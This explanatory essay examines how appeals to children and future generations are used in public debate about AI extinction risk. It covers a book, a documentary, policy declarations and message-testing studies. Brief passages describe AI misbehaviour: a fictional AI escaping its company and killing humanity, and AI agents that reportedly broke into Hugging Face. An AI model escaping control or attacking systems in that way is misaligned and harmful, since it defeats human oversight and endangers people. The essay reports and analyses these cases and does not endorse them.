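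The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. Readers could take "extinction" to mean their own death or the loss of everyone who might have lived later, whichever troubled them more. The word "alongside" makes the request fairly modest by putting AI on a list of dangers that governments already spend money on. This is close to what Shulman and Thornley recommend and far from Bostrom's principal moral priority.

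The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is misleading in one way, because many people want AI to be developed, whether to cure cancer or to make a fortune. The executives who signed expected great benefits from AI and were competing to deliver them. That makes restraining AI development a different problem from preventing a disaster that nobody wants.

But the sentence was easy to repeat, and probably easier for a politician to use than the image of an ocean of tears. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September.

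### "Everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize their argument in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Anyone" is aimed at readers who think the danger disappears if the right company or country wins the race. "Everyone" includes the reader, much as Scott Alexander had advised in 2022 with the phrase "you and everyone you know". It also includes children, though the title doesn't single them out. "If" makes the outcome conditional. Nobody has built superintelligence, so people can still decide not to.

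The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't contain a date. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. Someone who plays chess against the best computer program can't foresee its moves, but she can be confident that she'll lose. For readers who still want to see a route, they tell a long story about one possibility, in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and eventually wipes out humanity.

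The drawback of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that it leaves no room for doubt. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 30% should be very alarmed and might support much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but has to think their title is false. The title fits their demand for a worldwide ban better than it fits the beliefs of most people who are worried about AI.

It also leaves out every other way AI could do harm. One reader, commenting on a review of the book at BJGP Life, a website for British family doctors, granted that it made some attempt to sort the threats into kinds. But he thought the public conversation still lacked "a grammar for AI debate".

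### Why make a film about a baby?

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the fullest attempt so far to explain AI risk through a child. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in nearly 800 American cinemas two months later. An "apocaloptimist" takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously and hopes people can still steer between them.

Daniel Roher, who directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell, had just won an Oscar for his documentary *Navalny*. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that he turned the job down at first, but the producers persuaded him to take it. Around the time he started work, in 2023, he and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, learned that she was pregnant. On a Zoom call he suggested telling the story through the baby, an idea he described to TheWrap as "an ADHD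 impulse".

Tyrell's better reason for keeping the idea was that he thought many viewers would lose interest in 90 minutes of experts talking. The film therefore returns to Roher's home life between the difficult parts, in scenes Tyrell calls "lily pads". *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Roher was blunter on a festival panel, saying "People love babies!"

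The baby is partly a device for holding an audience, but that doesn't mean Roher is faking his fear. Tyrell, whose own child was born within a week of Roher's, told POV Magazine for *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis* that he had all the same panics and was glad to have had them off camera. In October, after a run of AI-driven hacks, Roher told Democracy Now! for *The AI Doc* (2026) that he was still "really scared".

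### "Are we doomed?"

Roher's team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people, and he filmed more than 40 of them, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Musk agreed but never came.

The best-known exchange is with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, whose 2023 talk on AI inspired the film. Roher tells him about the baby and asks, "Are we doomed?" Harris looks shaken and replies, "It's not good news." The camera then cuts away, although a father hearing this from a doctor would go on to ask how likely the worst outcome was and what anyone could do.

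Elsewhere in the film, Harris comes closer to a forecast when he says that friends of his who work on AI risk think their children "won't see high school", as Tallerico (2026) notes in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. American children start high school at about 14, so for a newborn this means a catastrophe before about 2040. This second-hand prediction is pessimistic even by the standards of the experts in this debate.

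Roher also asks his guests whether they would have a child today. According to Mowshowitz's *Movie Review*, Yudkowsky says he won't, while Amodei advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway. Nearly all the optimists think there has never been a better time. Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a child in March.

Whether to have a child is a good question for a film because the speaker has a personal stake in the answer, but it's a poor way to find out how dangerous AI is. Suppose two women both believe there is a 50% chance that everyone will die within 14 years. One decides against having a child who might never grow up. The other has a child because she thinks a short, happy childhood is better than no life at all. They disagree about whether never existing is a loss, even though they agree about AI. Mowshowitz takes extinction very seriously but sides with the second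 woman, because he thinks children are far better off with whatever time they get than if they had never existed.

The question also came too late for Roher, because Lindy was already pregnant. By the end of the film, his son has been born and is one of today's children.

### How does Roher treat optimists and sceptics?

Roher talks first to the people who expect disaster. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, explains instrumental convergence with the example of people building a road through an anthill without hating ants. Roher's wife, Lindy, then tells him she needs him to find some hope, so he turns to the optimists. He then talks to people worried about deepfakes, inequality and AI's water use, and finally to the company heads.

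The optimists mostly argue that technology has made life better before and will do so again. Mowshowitz points out that this doesn't answer Ladish, since we can infer little about machines that might outthink us from a long run of useful tools. He concedes that better arguments for low risk exist. A philosopher like Thorstad could have told Roher that wanting some power is very different from wanting to overthrow humanity, and it is a pity that none of the optimists do.

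The guests are also unevenly matched. Ostrovsky finds it "a little disconcerting" that the pessimists include one of the field's founders, an inventor of ChatGPT and a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, while the founder of LinkedIn and a physicist who became famous on Twitter speak for the optimists.

Ostrovsky adds that people who think AI is overhyped appear "mostly as a footnote". This is partly because Roher wants to know whether his baby son will die young or live in a paradise, and sceptics who expect neither have nothing to add to that story. They would rather talk about who is selling AI and who is being hurt by it now.

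Roher is gentle with the company heads. Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* (2026) complains that he congratulates Altman on becoming a father instead of pressing him on the environment, labour or misinformation. Ted Tremper, a producer, says the executives' empty answers are deliberate, because they show that even the people at the top have no plan. But viewers could just as easily take Altman's calm as expert reassurance. Having a child shows at most that he is confident, and he has a large financial interest in other people sharing that confidence. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) objects that the film hardly examines this conflict.

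### Does the personal story clarify the argument or replace it?

Reviewers disagreed sharply about Roher's personal approach. Third Coast Review (2026) said that making the subject personal is the only way to grasp it, and that the pregnancy works as a ticking clock. Tallerico, who has three children, called Roher's heartfelt curiosity "a strong approach", though he wanted harder questions about whether anyone but the rich would get the promised tutors and doctors. But Screen Daily (2026) said the personal story gets in the way of rigorous investigation, and TheWrap's reviewer felt that Roher was showing the whole world what a concerned father he is.

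The angriest criticism comes from Emily Bender, a linguist who appears in the film and thinks that both the fears and the promises are hype. She agreed to an interview because she expected Roher to make sense of the debate for his audience. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026), she and her co-author write that he lets his guests' imaginations sway him instead of checking what they say. For example, one speaker claims that AI can find the patterns of the entire universe just as it finds patterns in language, and nobody challenges him.

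Mowshowitz admires the film but describes it in much the same way. He agrees that Roher is swayed by whoever is in front of him, and he calls the middle of the film a quest to stop freaking out, regardless of the truth. He likes this because Roher doesn't hide it. Viewers can see that Roher is frightened and looking for comfort, and that nobody gives him a reason to feel comforted.

The film's approach works for Mowshowitz, who admits he isn't the target audience and knows the arguments well enough to notice when one is missing. Newcomers to the subject, whom Roher most wants to reach, are less likely to notice, so Bender's complaint has more force for them. But a more rigorous film might have bored them. Even with the baby in its story, *The AI Doc* took only about $1.3 million at the box office before it moved to streaming.

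According to Reeling Reviews' *The AI Doc*, the film nearly ends on footage of babies who represent our future. Lindy then asks Roher whether he really means to end on a "Kumbaya" moment, and he adds another ten or fifteen minutes urging viewers to campaign for regulation.

Roher's parents offer him a different comfort when he breaks down in front of them, reminding him that some apocalypse has always threatened. Roher told Hershberg in a Toronto Life interview that his grandfather was deported to Auschwitz at 14, was the only one of his family to survive, and later raised a family in Canada. Lindy says in the film that "the world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too". That has been true of every disaster so far because somebody has always been left to begin again, but Parfit's point is that a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so.

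The Center for Humane Technology now uses the film to recruit for a campaign, and tells viewers on its page *The AI Doc* that today's decisions about AI "will shape the next centuries". This longtermist claim may be right, but a film about one boy's future can't support it.

### Can optimists appeal to children too?

A week after the extinction statement, Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm funds AI companies, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called developing and spreading AI a moral obligation "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future", which roughly covers living adults, today's children and people not yet born. He promised every child an infinitely patient AI tutor that would offer "the machine version of infinite love". He wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could.

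Andreessen agrees with Bengio that we owe our children a good future, but he thinks AI will provide one, so he sees this duty as a reason to hurry. Roher's optimists reason in the same way when they say this is the best time in history to have a child. Both sides can make this parental argument, so it can't settle which of them is right about AI.

Safety advocates might reply that their mistake would be easier to correct, because a girl can recover from getting her tutor two years late but not from dying. But Andreessen thinks delay kills children too. In a manifesto later that year, he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

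Andreessen says an AI can't decide to kill us because it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. This is a weak answer to concerns about catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they weren't alive, and a system can do damage while pursuing the task it was trained for, whether or not it wants anything in the way people do.

### "AI is not the end of the world"

A third group thinks Roher's pessimists and optimists make the same mistake. Vox's *No, AI is not the end of the world* (2026), which makes "the case for AI realism", calls the pregnancy a smart choice because all parents wonder what sort of world they are making for their children. But it says the film arrived too late, when public attitudes to AI were already changing fast.

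The best-known version of realism comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In "AI as Normal Technology", which Prospect summarises, they argue that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but that it isn't magic. A better model takes months to invent, but hospitals, courts and factories usually take decades to work out how to use it. In that time, people can write rules, fix faults and keep the important decisions for themselves.

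Other writers object to the tone of the debate. Borella (2026) accepts that AI threatens jobs and strains power grids, but says these problems don't justify "existential catastrophizing". *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026) describes both talk of extinction and promises to cure cancer as the kind of sensational stories that surround any new technology. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) observes that many AI stories have a religious shape, in which upheaval has to come before paradise. That might explain why people like the stories, but it doesn't show that they are false.

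Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the strongest of these because it gives a reason to expect more time. It applies well to employment, where businesses have been slow to change, but less well to accidents inside AI companies. The attack on Hugging Face didn't involve any customers, so slow adoption offered no protection. A realist can fairly answer that better security could have prevented the attack, and that it killed nobody.

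Vox, Borella, Coyne and Thelot all wrote before that attack. *The AI vibe shift*, an essay in Freethink, reported that the conversation had moved from doom to everyday business problems. By September 2026, AI executives were calling for a slowdown, so the mood can shift back.

A realist would still have a useful answer for Roher, which is that his son will probably grow up and that Roher should pay attention to how AI affects the boy's school, friendships and first job.

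### What have governments promised later generations?

Governments made promises to future generations long before they worried about AI. In a 1997 declaration, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, said that present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" and that scientific and technological progress should not endanger the survival of the human species. They had genetics in mind, but a campaign against superintelligence could use the same wording.

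The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, is more cautious. It uses "future generations" only for people who don't exist yet, whereas campaigners usually include today's children. Governments commit to harnessing the benefits of new technologies and reducing the risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance". The declaration sets no limits on any technology, and no court can enforce it.

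The leaders mostly assumed that later generations would exist and promised to protect their needs and interests. Like the duty not to leave Maria a damaged climate, this promise is much more about how well people will live than about whether they will exist. However, the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement that includes the declaration, opens with a warning about "catastrophic and existential risks".

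The leaders dealt with AI mainly in another part of the pact, the Global Digital Compact, where they agreed to set up a scientific panel and an international dialogue on AI. Neither the compact nor the UN's text on future generations contains the longtermist argument that AI might determine whether those generations ever exist.

### What do young people ask for?

Young activists have helped present AI risk to the public. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a plan to let algorithms help decide which Californians stayed in jail before trial. The group, now called Encode, first focused on AI's immediate harms and later took up catastrophic risk. In October 2023, it joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter about present harms and emerging threats, in which they called for governments to license the most powerful AI systems.

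In 2024 Encode published *AI 2030*, which called on world leaders to protect basic rights and jobs, ban fully autonomous weapons, and cooperate internationally on safety by the end of the decade. The group also co-sponsored a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. These proposals don't depend on how many people might live in the far future, and most of the group's teenage members will be in their twenties by the 2030 deadline.

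Roher and Yudkowsky speak about children as people adults must save. Encode's members want a say in the decisions, which partly answers Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked for the public's consent. Younger children have also asked for a say. At a Children's AI Summit in London in February 2025, participants as young as eight helped write a manifesto for the politicians who met in Paris the following week.

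These groups can't speak for infants or for people not yet born. Their members are also volunteers who already care about AI, so we can't tell from their demands what most teenagers think.

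## Do appeals to children and later generations persuade people?

A message can win attention, concern, policy support or action, and it can achieve one of these without the next. A mother who comes across the trailer for *The AI Doc* may scroll past it, or she may watch it and begin to worry about her son. If she worries, she may tell a pollster that she wants the government to test AI systems, but never phone her senator. Campaigners can't learn whether she will call from a study that measures only how worried she feels.

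### Which messages do people choose?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) directly compared appeals to children with warnings of extinction. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

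Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The scores of the three messages about children were closer together than those for any other theme, so the exact approach seemed to matter less.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank behind Janků and colleagues' report. All three organisations want to mobilise the public on AI risk. The researchers believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to perform poorly. But their summary, the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, slightly overstates the result. It calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", whereas the full paper ranks it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

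A ranking also doesn't measure how well any message works. One message could rank first even if none of them persuaded anybody. Suppose that 3 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, 12 would sign after a message about jobs, 11 after one about children and 9 after one about extinction. The extinction message would rank last even though it tripled the number of signatures.

People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore worry many people but lead them to retrain rather than join a campaign.

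### Which dangers to children?

The case for the children theme in this test is about children's safety now. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss chatbots that form relationships with children, and their focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press linked to AI. A parent worried about chatbots can take away a child's phone tonight, but can't remove the child from a world that contains superintelligence.

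In his film, Roher asks whether his son will grow up at all, and Bengio worries about the world his grandson will live in. A voter could care a lot about chatbots and be unmoved by either man. So the good result for "children" doesn't show that people respond to warnings about the world their children will inherit, let alone warnings about people not yet born.

The paper comes closest to discussing later generations in a separate survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, which the Seismic Foundation used to look for groups that might take part in a campaign. One group, which it calls "World Guardians", was almost twice as likely as other people to worry that future generations will have it harder because of AI. The foundation estimates that these five countries contain 31.2 million World Guardians, and says they vote and sign petitions more than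 most people. This helps in deciding whom to talk to, but it doesn't show that talking about later generations would win over anyone else. Also, "have it harder" suggests a worse life, whereas Bostrom feared that later generations would never exist.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches to measure attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after news of Raine's death. Searches are real behaviour, so they are better evidence than people's guesses about what they would do. But the coverage included a lawsuit, so people may have searched for regulation because reporters were writing about the law. The researchers also warn that search figures fluctuate with the news.

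The researchers offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Research in other fields supports all three effects, but the researchers concede that they have no direct evidence of them in messages about AI.

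*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war might provoke a backlash from people who don't find the comparison credible, although some of them might still support action on AI. The data behind that suggestion don't clearly show a backlash.

### Would a letter from your own child change your mind?

The best test of an appeal to the world children will inherit is a study about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,654 American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which stops them from choosing whichever result looks best. A university grant paid for the work, and the researchers declared no competing interests.

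Every parent received two descriptions of the year 2050, one in which people had done little about climate change and one in which they had done a lot. The researchers assigned parents at random to one of three versions:

- a dry policy report;
- a letter from a stranger living in 2050, written by an AI model;
- a similar letter that seemed to come from the parent's own child, for which the parent supplied the child's name, age, gender and location and chose a picture.

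Both letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on what parents supported or did. On a seven-point scale of support for a package of climate policies, parents who read their child's letter scored 0.05 points lower than those who read the report (95% confidence interval from 0.25 lower to 0.14 higher). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who gave was 4 percentage points higher among those who read their child's letter (interval from 2 points lower to 10 points higher).

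The result for policy support rules out a large benefit. The result for donations is less conclusive because the experiment can't rule out an increase of ten donors in every hundred, which would be a large gain for a charity.

The study found no detectable difference between the child's letter and the stranger's on either outcome. This is the closest comparison here between today's children and later generations, since a stranger alive in 2050 might not have been born yet.

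The sample should have made the letters look more persuasive, because the researchers counted only parents who had opened both descriptions of 2050. That left 659 parents in the report group, 515 who read the stranger's letter and 480 who read their child's. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of parents given the report opened both descriptions, compared with only about 59% of those given their child's letter. The parents who kept reading their child's letter were probably more sympathetic than those who stopped, but they still showed no extra support.

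### Where did the empathy go?

Support for the policies was about 0.52 points higher among parents who felt one point more empathy. The child's letter raised empathy by 0.54 points, so if empathy caused that support, the letter should have raised support by about 0.28 points (0.54 × 0.52). Support didn't rise, so either empathy doesn't cause support or the letter also had an effect that lowered support.

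Powdthavee and colleagues suspect that the letters discouraged parents. Both letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.30 points for the child's letter, and parents who thought it less likely supported the policies less. By the researchers' figures, this would account for only about 0.08 of the missing 0.28 points (0.30 × 0.25). These analyses were also exploratory, and the researchers treat them with caution.

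Other experiments have had more success with parents. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fornwagner and Hauser in which parents invested substantially more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. In a 2023 study by Syropoulos and colleagues, people who wrote a letter to their future child gave more to environmental causes than people who received a general message. Letters to future generations were also among the most successful methods in a 63-country study of ways to raise support for climate policy.

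People in those letter studies wrote the letters themselves, while people in the experiment that failed read one written by a machine. Putting your hopes for your daughter into words may commit you to them in a way that reading imagined complaints from her doesn't. If so, a campaign would do better to ask parents to write than to show them someone else's baby. But this explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too.

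### How much of this applies to AI?

The warning about climate appeals also applies to AI. People can feel more for someone in 2050 without changing their political opinions, so tears at a screening of *The AI Doc* would be poor evidence that the film had won support for regulation.

The effect may be a different size for AI. Most American parents had heard about climate change for years before the letter arrived, and many had already taken sides. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults, describes AI as not polarised. Parents who haven't made up their minds should be easier to persuade, in either direction.

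The climate package was also expensive. It included higher income tax and less military spending, and the researchers told parents that the tax would affect their own finances. A voter who supports safety tests for AI companies gives up very little, but MIRI's worldwide ban might delay a cure she needs. The climate result is therefore probably a better guide to support for the ban than to support for the tests.

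The letter would also be hard to adapt to AI. A grown-up daughter can write home from 2050 about floods and heatwaves, but nobody would be left to write if AI had killed everyone. Campaigners could instead describe a dictatorship or a world in which people had lost control, or they could leave the page blank. Having an AI write the warning would also be awkward.

The experiment compared letters with a factual report about the same two futures, so it tested whether a child's voice adds anything to the facts, but not whether the facts themselves persuade people.

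### Can warnings of extinction work?

An hour of argument about extinction can change what an interested audience believes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

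About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

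Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and they were already far more worried than most people. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. Some people may also have given higher ratings out of politeness after hearing him speak. The survey measured concern and priorities immediately after the event, so it can't show whether anyone wrote to a politician or still felt the same way a month later.

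A much shorter text may also work. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's example of a young business owner. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read an alarming article know which answer is expected, and measuring their views before and after reading would be more reliable than asking them how their views changed.

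These results can be reconciled with the message test. If most people avoid reminders of death, they won't come to a lecture about extinction or choose a slogan about it, but the few who come may find the argument convincing. Warnings about extinction would then attract little attention, though they would be a reasonable way to increase concern among people who are already listening.

### What order do campaign researchers recommend?

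The research firm Engagious tried to solve this problem by putting extinction near the end. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of it. The firm recommends this order:

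1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by the attack on Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or dominate others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific remedies, such as government safety tests, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch".

Children appear at the start, among the present problems. Later generations don't appear at all.

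The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. The firm says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering.

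An actual event may well persuade people better than an executive's prediction, particularly people who don't trust the executive. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and said that AI dehumanises people instead of saying that it makes them dumber. The groups also met after more news had come out. The summary doesn't give scores, the number of participants or the sponsor, so readers can't judge how large the effect was.

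It also doesn't report a test of the reverse order. Engagious expected from the start that present worries would prepare people for future ones. Clearer Thinking's survey of 16 worries about AI offers some indirect support for this expectation. People who worried a lot about one tended to worry about the others, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. But this could just mean that some people are worriers. It doesn't show that a mother who becomes more anxious about chatbots will then become more anxious about superintelligence.

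Warnings of catastrophe may not be necessary to win support. In the July groups, people backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future disasters.

### What do voters already want?

Polls find high support for regulation among people who have heard no appeal. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute favours stronger rules, and its wording of the choices matters.

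Voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording probably favored standards, because that option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users. Voters also preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules.

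So the share of voters who "support a ban" can be 21% or 63%, depending on which other options the pollster offers. Voters seem to prefer conditions to a ban. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it, a position close to that of the Statement on Superintelligence. That figure is probably somewhat high too, because some people will agree with almost any statement that sounds sensible.

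The Wisconsin survey found that Americans see both risks and benefits in AI, which seems less negative than the results of polls by campaigning groups. Part of the difference may come from the answer choices. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked voters whether AI was "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting", and counted the 71% who chose either of the first two as negative. Someone who expects AI to bring both cures and job losses might reasonably have chosen "concerning".

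### Does it help optimists to mention children?

Toscano and Stone also tested whether voters agreed with Andreessen's claim that we have a moral obligation "to our children", among others, to develop AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. The survey presented statements by several public figures without their names.

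Andreessen's statement did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Sam Altman's prediction that AI would speed up science and greatly improve people's lives didn't mention children, and 38% agreed with it while 18% disagreed. Pope Leo XIV's statement did best, with 60% agreeing that the people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and a reverence for life.

We can't conclude that mentioning children hurt Andreessen, because his statement also said that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created and that we shouldn't fear it. A voter could reject either claim while wanting the best for her children. The Engagious groups didn't believe in the patient AI tutor he promises children, which also hints that his approach isn't very persuasive.

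To isolate the effect of the phrase, researchers could show one group of voters Andreessen's original statement and a second group the same statement without "to our children". They could do the same with a safety advocate's warning, and add a third group that reads nothing. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports similar experiments on 7,867 American adults, in which some people read a short message and others went straight to the questions. Those messages were about bias in AI systems, so the results don't show how an appeal to children affects people.

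In the family institute's one experiment that involved children, Toscano and Stone described a candidate, randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked people whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for companies whose AI harms children helped candidates of both parties. However, people often misjudge how they would vote, and this experiment, too, concerned harm to children now.

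When asked, voters took larger disasters as seriously as harm to one teenager, though people may still choose to read about the teenager. Seventy percent wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety-Test AI* also reports that Trump and Harris voters equally support testing AI for national security and for the well-being of families.

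### What did each study measure?

| Study | Appeal or question | Result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes, including children's safety now and extinction | Which message people find most compelling; attention, through searches |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | A letter from one's child, or a stranger, in 2050 about climate | Empathy, policy support and one small action |
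| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion about extinction | Concern, and agreement that the risk is a priority |
| Engagious | A script that moves from present to future dangers | Reactions to the script, including concern and policy support |
| AI Policy Institute | Choices between policies | Concern and policy support |
| Toscano and Stone | Public figures' statements, policies and candidates | Agreement, concern, policy support and stated voting plans |

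Apart from the search figures, the only behaviour in the table is a parent's decision about 50 cents. A campaign that wants to change the law would get much better evidence from signed petitions, calls to Congress or votes.

### Do parents worry more than other adults?

In Toscano and Stone's survey, 38% of American parents feared for their children's job prospects because of AI. More of them worried about their children's health (51%), safety from crime (50%) and education (47%), and fewer about climate change (21%). If parents find AI more troubling than climate change, an appeal on behalf of their children might work better for AI than it did in the letter experiment, although these parents were thinking about careers rather than extinction.

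The survey asked only parents this question, so it can't show whether they worry more than adults without children. The message test gives a partial comparison. Adults without children ranked the messages about children second, as respondents did overall, so people didn't need a child of their own to find them compelling. Women responded to them more strongly than men did. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, and many of these respondents are presumably grandparents.

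Older people are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Parents might seem more worried than other adults only because fewer of them are in their early twenties, so comparisons between the two groups need to account for age.

The age gap is also the opposite of what Bostrom's model would predict if people thought only about their own lifespans, which is that the old would most favor an early launch. Retired voters may be thinking of their grandchildren, as Bengio does, but they may also be worried about telephone scams or dislike a technology they seldom use. The poll doesn't show which of these reasons explains the gap.

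## Does concern for later generations compete with protecting children now?

A retired voter can fear both that a chatbot might harm her grandson this year and that a superintelligence might kill him in ten years, but the Senate has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Critics of safety advocates say that talk of distant catastrophe takes attention and money away from people who are suffering now. Many add that it benefits the companies that build AI. Researchers can test whether the warnings distract people. That is a separate question from whose interests the warnings serve, since a company can profit from a warning that is true.

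### What do the critics say?

The broadest attack is Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Effective altruists began by raising money to fight poverty and improve the treatment of farm animals. Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues that longtermism draws them away from this work because it lets the trillions of people who might live later outweigh anyone in trouble today. Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI and engineered diseases because it is less likely to cause extinction, though it is already killing people and driving others from their homes.

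A longtermist could reply that a hospital treats heart attacks before broken arms and still sets the arms. But a hospital can do both only if it has enough staff. Crary also has a deeper objection, which changing the ranking would not answer. She thinks you have to know an injustice's history to see what is wrong, so nobody can understand it by adding up wellbeing from a detached point of view. She therefore rejects even Peter Singer's proposal that effective altruists return to working on poverty and education, since it would leave unjust institutions alone.

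Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that future people matter. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. Like Shulman and Thornley, they object that the number of possible descendants outweighs everything else in the calculation. They add that the probability of disaster is a personal judgment, while human rights violations are left out of the calculation because they have no number.

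Loi and his co-authors also describe a route to disaster that they think longtermists neglect. In this scenario, governments violate human rights, democracy weakens, countries can no longer cooperate, and nobody can deal with an existential threat when it comes. If that is right, defending rights now also protects later generations. They admit it would take more research to show that longtermists are biased against such routes.

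The objection about numbers works against anyone who decides every question by counting future people, but not against Ord, who would limit the sacrifice, or a mother who fears for her own son.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, trace the drive to build human-level AI back to twentieth-century eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that people in these movements use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she could once avoid people who held these views, but they now have so much influence over funding that they are "preventing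 me from doing my job".

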